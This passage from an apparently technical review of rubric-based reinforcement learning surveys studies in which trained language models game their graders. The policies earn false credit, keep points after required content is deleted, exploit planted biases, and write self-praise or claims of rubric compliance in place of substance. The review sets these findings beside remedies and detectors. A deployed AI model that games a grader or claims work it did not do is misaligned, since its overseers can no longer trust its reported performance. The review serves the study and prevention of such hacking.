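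Variance weighting could make the imbalance worse. If two criteria have the same pass rate but gains of 20 and 4, the first has about 25 times the variance, ignoring noise. DIVA can use continuous scores, so with scores like these it would give the most weight to the criterion that already had the most influence. POW3R avoids this problem by using yes-or-no verdicts, but these produce more ties.

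## How training exploits the grader's mistakes, 2026

The weighting rules in the last two sections mostly take the grader's verdicts as given. An occasional wrong verdict only makes the score less precise in a one-off test, but it matters more in training. When a response earns undeserved credit for some feature, the update makes that feature more common, and the grader then credits it in more responses.

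The training reward can't show this because it comes from the same grader, so Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI regraded their policies' responses with a *reference panel* of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The policies never trained on the panel's verdicts.

### A weak grader and a strong one

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, all with RubricHub rubrics. They ran each experiment twice and changed only the grader. To choose the two graders, they had several candidates grade the untrained policy's responses and compared the verdicts with the panel's majority:

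| Grader | Medicine: agrees with panel | Medicine: false credit | Science: agrees with panel | Science: false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (not used) | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

False credit is the share of all verdicts in which the grader passes a criterion that the panel rejects. Most of the weaker graders' mistakes are false passes, the kind a policy can exploit to raise its reward.

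Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts. They call a criterion *newly credited* if the training grader passes it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited weight that all three panel members reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose four criteria worth 10, 8, 5 and 2 points are newly credited, and all three panel members reject the ones worth 8 and 2. The exploitation rate is then 10/25, or 40%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count, which keeps the estimate conservative.

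| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-grader medical run, the panel unanimously rejected almost two-thirds of the newly credited weight. The rejected share rose in the same way for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and increasing by about 25 points, so a more capable policy doesn't avoid the problem.

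The rate may overstate how much better the policy became at fooling the grader. A criterion counts as newly credited whenever it failed at the previous checkpoint, even if it had passed before that. Answers vary between checkpoints, so some verdicts flip by chance, and these flips make up a larger share of the new credit once real improvement slows.

The quality scores are clearer evidence of harm. In the weak-grader medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. In the strong-grader run, the HealthBench score reached 31.9 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

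### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of false credit from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case without mentioning the topic, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for at least three items with an explanation of each, and the response only names several |
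| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The response makes a recommendation but leaves out the required reason for it |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | The response is on the right topic but never makes the specific claim |

Criterion B of the chest-pain rubric asks for a list of symptoms to report. A grader would make the third error if it passed a response on this criterion just for mentioning heart symptoms in general.

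The grader still passed some compound criteria that responses only partly met, even though the grading instructions required responses to meet every part. Splitting such criteria into single points, as several rubric-writing methods do, gives the grader fewer chances to make this error.

The weak grader gave false credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. The researchers conclude that these errors reflect general limits of checking text against a rubric. But the same two models described and sorted every case, which could explain some of the similarity.

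### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Regrading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no grader, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. At each checkpoint:

1. They add the rubric to the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 test prompts.
2. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response with the rubric in the prompt, and again without it.
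3. They subtract the first figure from the second and average the result over all responses.

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

If the averages are −1.0 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves toward zero as the policy becomes more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Learning to fool the grader does not directly shrink the gap.

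The signal is useful only if the responses written with the rubric are good. In the weak-grader medical run, the panel scored these responses between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, while ordinary responses never scored above 0.38. Even the untrained policy, given the rubric, scored far higher than the trained policy without it.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak graders, the gap stopped closing or began to widen partway through, which the training reward did not show. Stopping at the right time improved the panel's score only slightly, however. In the medical runs with the weak grader, the checkpoint with the smallest gap lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while the one with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The saving in computation could be larger, since for the 7-billion-parameter policy both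 the gap and the panel's score were best at step 250 of 475.

### Credit for deleted content

Fan and Yoon studied what they call *vacuous credit*, the most extreme kind of false credit, where the response contains none of the required content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still marks the criterion as met.

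To test how much a grader's verdict depends on the required content, they took 1,000 training responses that had received credit and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. One version lost everything the criterion required but kept the general statements around it. The other lost general statements but kept the required content. The table shows how many of the original awards each grader still gave:

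| Grader | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If the graders had relied on the required content, the first column would be close to zero. Assuming GPT-5.5 removed all of that content, the surrounding text was usually enough to earn the credit. The policy could therefore stop providing the content and usually keep the points. This doesn't mean that 82% of awards in training were undeserved, because the original responses did contain the content.

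One false award can reverse an update. Suppose three responses to the chest-pain prompt all tell the son to call an ambulance (5 points). Two of them also advise keeping the father seated (2 points). The third gives no list of symptoms, but the grader credits it with one (3 points):

| Response | Reward given | Advantage | Correct reward | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the advice on sitting | 0.7 | −0.71 | 0.7 | +0.71 |
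| One with false credit for symptoms | 0.8 | +1.41 | 0.5 | −1.41 |

The false award makes the least helpful response the one that training reinforces.

### Requiring evidence for every point

Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the grader give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion:

- *satisfaction*, whether the response meets the requirement;
- *coverage*, whether the response contains the information or action the criterion asks for;
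- *support*, whether the response and the permitted sources back up what the response claims.

The lowest score decides how much credit the criterion earns:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\; \text{coverage},\; \text{support})$$

For the stent example, the scores might be 1.0 for satisfaction, 0 for coverage and 0.8 for support. Averaging them would still give the response 0.6, but taking the minimum would give it 0. Coverage alone isn't enough either, because a response that gives the wrong sample size covers the requested information but fails a criterion that requires the correct number.

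Another score measures how well the evidence supports the whole response and caps the total reward, so a response can't earn full marks on the rubric while making unsupported claims elsewhere.

Without these evidence checks, the score fell by 1.22 points on difficult health conversations and by 2.59 on questions about dental X-rays, based on one training run each. The effect on false credit is harder to predict because the same model gives all three scores, so its errors probably overlap. If the errors were unrelated and each score were wrongly high in 20% of cases, all three would be wrongly high together in 0.8%.

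The training reward therefore also includes a check that doesn't rely on the grader. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's response. The researchers keep only questions that this model can't answer from the question and options alone, so if it answers correctly, the information probably came from the response.

Some vacuous credit comes from loose wording. A remark that guidelines vary could reasonably meet the criterion "considers the patient's location", but not "asks for the patient's location". The system proposes such rewordings between training stages. It accepts one only if the new wording brings the grader closer to a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate review confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. Most methods for revising rubrics during training lack this kind of safeguard.

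### Hiding the answer from the grader

A grader that has the right answer may credit a response that never gives it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tried to prevent this in training on questions about images. When a criterion has a checkable answer, their grader only extracts the response's value, without access to the correct one, and a program compares the two. For other criteria, the grader gets a written reference but not the image, so it can't work out the answer itself.

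The researchers tested the grader on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 faulty ones. The first column of figures shows accuracy on the ordinary responses. The others show how often three kinds of faulty response received undeserved credit:

| Grading method | Ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted inputs and program checks | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
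| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Unrestricted inputs, including correct answers | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The methods are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, so a developer who measured only that accuracy would miss the weaknesses. The restrictions reduce undeserved credit by a few percentage points, but a policy can still exploit a grader that passes 18% of deceptive responses.

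The same approach could work for some criteria in open-ended text. In the bicarbonate question from the first rubric-training experiments, the grader could extract the recommended first dose and a program could check whether it was close to 150 mEq. But rubric writers often put the correct answer in the criterion, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, so that recognizing it doesn't require knowledge of the subject. This may also lead the grader to report finding that answer in responses that don't contain it.

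### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all of the grader's biases or the moment when the policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make both observable by adding a known bias. In their environment, called CHERRL, one grader scores the response normally and another looks only for a chosen feature. The policy trains on the combined reward:

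$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The language model that gives the clean score has its own biases, but any gap between the two rewards must come from the planted bias.

The researchers date the start of hacking to the first step at which both the gap between the rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature have passed their thresholds. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result.

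Qwen3-4B was trained on instruction following and on health questions with four planted preferences. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which hacking started, followed by an odds ratio comparing how common the preferred feature was among good and poor answers in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common among good answers.

| Planted preference | Instruction following | Health |
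|---|---|---|
| Certain words | step 116 (1.09) | step 91 (0.91) |
| Phrases of blessing | no hacking | step 68 (1.02) |
| A fixed output format | step 301 (0.86) | no hacking |
| Self-praise | step 478 (0.53) | step 460 (0.57) |

Within each task, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. A likely reason is that training on the clean score makes any feature that tends to appear in good answers more common, even if it doesn't improve them. Early on, self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so this training would have made it less common at first. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how rare each feature was at the start. The researchers suggest that rarity explains why two runs showed no hacking.

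Once a policy has found a bias, it seems to exploit it more slowly if the rewarded feature is harder to produce. When asked directly, the untrained model produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. The format also spread most slowly, taking about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus.

Self-praise started late in training but lowered the HealthBench score the most. The policy that learned it scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. The policies that learned to use certain words or blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, respectively, so they missed most of the gain from training but did not fall below the starting score.

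The environment can also test ways of detecting hacking from training logs. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. It isn't given the clean scores or the planted bias. Across six runs, its best version's estimates of when hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps. General coding agents were off by 198 to 420, and monitors that read each step's responses separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Since hacking occurred in all six, this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Detection may also be harder when a grader has several weak biases instead of a single strong one.

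### Claiming to have met the rubric

Huang and colleagues (2025) found that policies also learn self-praise without a planted bias. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct version, in which the policy generates a claim that its answer is correct or complete instead of the required content, and the grader accepts the claim.

It appeared in a common two-stage procedure for science questions. A larger model first wrote answers with the rubric in view and instructions to maximize the score. The policy imitated these answers and then trained on rubric rewards. By step 600, a search for typical words and phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses. The same grader then marked the flagged responses again, with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of its original score had depended on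 these claims.

The researchers compared this with a different first stage, *on-policy distillation*. The policy writes its own responses and learns, at each token, to match the probabilities of a larger model that can see the rubric. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and regrading lowered the score from 0.894 to 0.889.

Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers sometimes included claims of compliance, which the policy copied and reinforcement learning then amplified. In a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score, the policy still learned to write outlines that earned credit for content they didn't contain, much like the overviews Viswanathan and colleagues saw in 2025.

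For their final evaluation, the researchers required the grader to quote the passage that meets each content criterion, and they checked that the quotation appeared in the response. This makes it harder for the grader to give credit for content that isn't there, though it could still quote a passage that doesn't meet the criterion.

### Stronger graders and their limits

The simplest remedy is a better grader, but using one to grade every response in training is expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded training responses with GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for checks every 20 steps, because Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token.

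Training a smaller model to grade may be cheaper. Yu and colleagues had several leading models grade sample responses, combined their verdicts and trained their own grader to reproduce them. Measured against those combined verdicts, its accuracy on single criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%. A grader trained this way can also learn the mistakes those models share.

Reference panels also consist of language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The panel members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Requiring the panel to be unanimous didn't raise its score above those of its members.

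By this measure the panel was no more accurate than the strong grader it was checking, so some of the 15% to 28% of newly credited weight that it rejected in the strong-grader runs may have been deserved. The weak grader's results are harder to explain by panel error, because its exploitation rate was much higher and rose during training. The panel's accuracy matters most on responses from policies trained against a grader, but the comparison with experts used responses from older GPT-4 models.

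Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference rather than the truth, and accept that it may make some of the same mistakes as the training graders. A better grader can't correct a rubric that leaves out part of what makes an answer good. They tested for such omissions separately by having the same models compare responses without a rubric.

### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues keep the cheap grader but leave a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step, so the model being trained can rely less on the grader's mistakes. With ten criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, five random criteria count toward the reward at one step, and a new random five count the next time training reaches the prompt. The same five apply to all responses in a group, so their rewards remain comparable. The method needs no extra requests to the grader.

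When Qwen3-8B was trained without dropout, the stronger grader's score on difficult HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. On ResearchQA, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, responses to the science prompts were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

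The table shows the stronger grader's average score over steps 400 to 600, after the peaks:

| Policy | HealthBench: no dropout | HealthBench: 30% | HealthBench: 50% | ResearchQA: no dropout | ResearchQA: 30% | ResearchQA: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

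Dropout helped in nearly every case, but it only slowed the decline. The 8-billion-parameter policy still lost 16 to 18 points from its peak on ResearchQA. Peak scores were mostly similar with and without dropout, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain less from it. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The researchers explain intuitively why dropping criteria at random works. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If every criterion has an even chance of dropping out, both leads average 2 points. The first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Responses that are better in several ways therefore get a steadier reward than those whose lead comes from one trick.

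However, a trick that satisfies several similar criteria can survive dropout. If two criteria mean nearly the same thing, a 50% dropout rate removes both only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so both are removed half the time. This further improved the scores given by the stronger grader at all three model sizes.

Dropping as much as 60% of the rubric left the medical score 0.5 points below training without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that separate the responses, did worse still, scoring 27.0% compared with 28.2% for the unmodified reward. It also had the largest share of criteria that the training grader passed and the stronger grader rejected. Yang, Guo and colleagues suspect that a policy's responses often differ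 most on the criteria it is learning to exploit, so POW3R would increase the reward for exploiting them.

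## When a correctly graded rubric favours worse answers, 2026

Better graders, evidence checks and Rubric Dropout all address wrong verdicts, but a rubric can also reward a bad response when every verdict is right. Suppose a response to the chest-pain prompt tells the son to call an ambulance, lists the symptoms to report, advises keeping the father seated and recommends no medicine. It also says chest pain without arm pain is never a heart attack. That claim is false and dangerous, but no criterion covers it, so the response earns the full reward of 1.00.

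Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this fault in their medical run with the strong grader, where grading errors were least likely to explain it. They compared the untrained and fully trained policies' answers to 500 prompts. Their three-model reference panel judged each pair with the rubric and again without it.

### The same graders with and without the rubric

The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without one. Both methods produced a clear majority winner on 432 prompts, and they agreed on only 27.8% of them. On 304 of those 432 prompts, the panel favored the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained policy without it.

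When judging without the rubric, the models also rated each answer from 1 (worst) to 7 (best):

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The overall rating fell in all four main runs. With the strong training grader, it fell by about 1 point in medicine and 0.3 in science. With the weak one, it fell by about 2.3 and 1.7. The strong grader's more accurate verdicts therefore prevented much, but not all, of the decline.

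The rubric-free graders' instructions may have contributed to the result. These graders had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it draws attention to the faults that the trained answers had.

### Why the rubric paid for longer answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics contain. A *presence criterion* rewards a response for containing something, and an *avoidance criterion* rewards it for avoiding a fault. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria (the first five rows below) carried 90.2% of the weight and avoidance criteria (the last two) carried 8.6%. The rest fitted neither group.

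| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Points earned, untrained | Points earned, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
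| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, improved the most. Overall, the share of presence points earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which raised the total score by about 13.4 points out of 100. The share of avoidance points earned fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered it by about 0.2 points. Even if the trained policy had failed every avoidance criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points and still scored well above the untrained one.

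The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but there are too many ways for an answer to be padded, misleading or subtly wrong to list them all. HealthBench's physicians wrote many criteria with negative points, but presence criteria still hold 76.1% of the weight, compared with 22.5% for avoidance criteria.

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the factual claims in answers from eight checkpoints and compared answers to the same prompt. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was unrelated to the presence score (−0.01). The policy may simply have made more claims, each about as likely to be wrong as before.

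Answers grew longer, presence scores rose and false claims increased over the same training run, so the correlations between them can't show that one caused another. A direct test would be to train a second policy on rubrics that give more weight to avoidance and check whether it makes fewer false claims. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench prompts, but that result doesn't provide such a test because the answers came from the same policy, trained on the presence-heavy rubrics.

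### What human readers could settle

The graders are language models both with and without the rubric, and the choice of model can decide the result. In September 2026, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reported blind, rubric-free comparisons between an untrained Qwen3-4B and versions trained on rubric rewards. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the **untrained** model:

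| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| General chat | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in chat and writing, so rubric rewards don't always make answers worse. In science the judges disagreed. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the completeness as worth the extra length.

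Neither paper reports a human comparison of the answers. Physicians or scientists could check whether the claims the graders marked false are in fact false, which would show whether correctness declined. People who ask such questions could choose between the two answers without seeing a rubric, which would show how much the lost conciseness matters to them.

### Grouping criteria so that they must hold together

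*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for a missed essential one. It evaluates policies on *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, and *appropriateness*, the score on the physicians' consensus criteria.

Training with a weighted sum on RubricHub's medical prompts raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy answered with 10,890 characters. It failed both consensus criteria for that prompt, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not get lost in verbose text.

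The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts to measure how each change affected the reward. Naming a checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing alone changed it by 1.1 points, so neither the deletion nor the needless test had a clear effect.

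Their remedy, ProRubric, rewrites each rubric once before training:

1. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five phases, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go.
2. It rewrites each phase as a single description that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the phase whatever else the response contains.
3. The phase gets the sum of its criteria's absolute weights.

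During training, the grader returns one verdict per phase, and the phase counts only if all of its requirements hold. Leaving the failure clause aside, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in phase $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a fault. Getting better at one criterion therefore raises the reward only when the response also satisfies every other criterion in that phase. If there are two others and the policy satisfies each half of the time, independently, the improvement raises the average reward by a quarter of what it would if the policy always satisfied both.

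Suppose the chest-pain rubric groups the criteria on calling an ambulance and avoiding someone else's medicine into one phase (9 points), and the criteria on listing symptoms and advising how to sit into another (5 points). Response 1 then scores 9/14, or 0.64. Response 2, which recommends the medicine, scores 0.36, and the apology scores 0. The advantage of Response 2 drops from +0.54 to +0.09, so training still reinforces it, but only slightly. If all four criteria were in one phase, every response would score 0 and training would have no signal to learn from.

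One of the paper's rubrics shows the same limit. A user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric groups 32 criteria into four phases: recognizing the emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). A response that presents the situation as non-urgent fails the emergency phase. Because ProRubric adds the phase scores together, that response could still earn the other 174 of 233 points, or 75%, whereas a veto would cancel all of them.

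### Which changes helped

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with many variations of the reward. Each trained result is an average over three runs, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
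| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for moving away from the starting model | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria, only grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall rating based on the original criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 appropriateness points lost, which is good evidence that the weighted sum is part of the problem. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points, but its policy remained 17.3 points below the untrained model. The failure clauses account for about 2.3 points, less than the typical variation between ProRubric runs.

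The overall rating, the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues tested in 2025, did as well as ProRubric in medicine without any rewriting, but less well in science. In science, training with a weighted sum lowered scores on a separate measure of appropriateness by 11.2 points. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, and the other changes to aggregation recovered at most 3.2.

The title's claim of "answering worse" also depends on the judge. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric policy in 33.1% of decided medical comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna did in 80.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written the ProRubric phases, though using phases from a different model changed appropriateness by less than 2 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria was 0.62, close to the 0.65 between physicians.

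ProRubric also had a higher average score than the weighted sum across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, chat and writing. The averages were 46.9 and 45.6, or 52.2 and 50.4 with the larger Qwen3-8B. ProRubric lowered scores on ResearchQA by 1 to 2 points, because that test rewards broad coverage.

A policy trained to imitate RubricHub's highest-scoring answers scored 66.3 on medical appropriateness, higher than the untrained model and the policies trained with either reward. Its overall HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. But those answers came from a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and imitation lowered GPQA-Diamond scores by 5 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger.

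### Attacking a rubric before training

ProRubric changes how criteria count but adds few new ones, so it can still miss a false claim that nobody anticipated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for such gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats two steps:

1. **Attack.** A model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion while failing the task. The attack succeeds if the grader gives the answer full marks and a judge that can't see the rubric confirms a serious defect.
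2. **Repair.** Another model revises the rubric. The revision stands if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are still in place.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. The repair process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

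Across nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written from the prompt alone and 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method of comparing strong responses. When the attacker described possible defects but didn't write an answer, accuracy was 71.7%, so the bad answers seem to matter more than asking a model to criticize its own rubric. On one test suite, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the rubrics didn't improve just by getting longer.

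Training on 2,000 chat prompts with these rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. With Qwen2.5-7B, the AlpacaEval win rate was 39.6%, about the same as the 40.0% with Zhang and colleagues' rubrics. After correction for length it was higher, at 33.6% compared with 31.9%, which suggests that less of the gain came from longer answers. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, but they didn't count false claims in the trained policies' answers.

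An attack succeeds only if the answer gets full marks. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, even the trained policy earned only 42.7% of the points, and most of its answers were far from perfect. The search therefore doesn't test whether answers like these make up for an essential omission with easy points. The same model fills every role except grader, so it won't confirm or repair a fault it fails to detect. The process takes several rounds of model requests per rubric, but runs only once, before training.

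### Penalties, length limits and an overall score

Penalties are the most direct response to a rubric dominated by presence criteria. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) use them in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* to train Kimi-K2.7 to answer questions about long professional documents. Their experts write two types of criterion. The first covers what the user would expect, with a weight of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 depending on severity. The second, called a "dodged bullet," covers a likely error that the prompt doesn't mention. Committing the error lowers the reward, and avoiding it earns nothing. The total can't fall below zero.

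The share of test answers that met every criterion rose from 11.0% to 24.5% after one round of distillation and one of rubric training, while average output barely changed, from 9,803 to 9,733 tokens. So rubric rewards can improve results without making answers longer. Mehta and colleagues report no run without the penalties, so the stable length could come from the penalties, the distillation round, or the tasks, which ask for specific findings in a document.

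Other evidence on penalties is mixed. Penalties lowered the HealthBench score in RubricHub's experiments, but Tian and colleagues found that criteria about flaws seen in the policy's own answers helped. The science rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contained negative weights, but training on them lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. A penalty covers only the fault it is written for, so someone has to foresee the fault or find it in the policy's answers.

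**Length limits** are easier to apply but treat useful and useless text alike. Halving the maximum length shortened answers by 42% but raised appropriateness by only about a point, and coverage fell by 1.7. The answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so a stricter limit might do more. However, length doesn't explain the whole difference between ProRubric and the weighted-sum policy. When both had to answer within 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers in 83% of decided comparisons.

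A penalty for moving away from the starting model also shortens answers, but a strong one mostly prevents learning. With the weighted sum, the strong penalty preserved most of the appropriateness but reduced the gain in coverage from 5.5 points to 1.8. ProRubric with a penalty a quarter as strong was a better compromise. It scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, with answers of about 4,900 characters.

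An **overall score** can catch faults that no criterion lists. The researchers tested a limited version by adding one criterion to every rubric, which covers whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the user. With a weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. Omitted criteria therefore matter as well as the use of a weighted sum, as Mahmoud and colleagues had proposed. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1, and coverage didn't fall in either case. But the new criterion covers nearly the same qualities as the consensus criteria used in the test, so the gains may overstate how much the answers improved.

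Such a broad criterion also leaves more to the grader's judgement. The training grader failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on it. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%, so the criterion mainly discouraged extra material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rechecked a sample of the failures among the unedited answers and judged 52.0% of them unwarranted.

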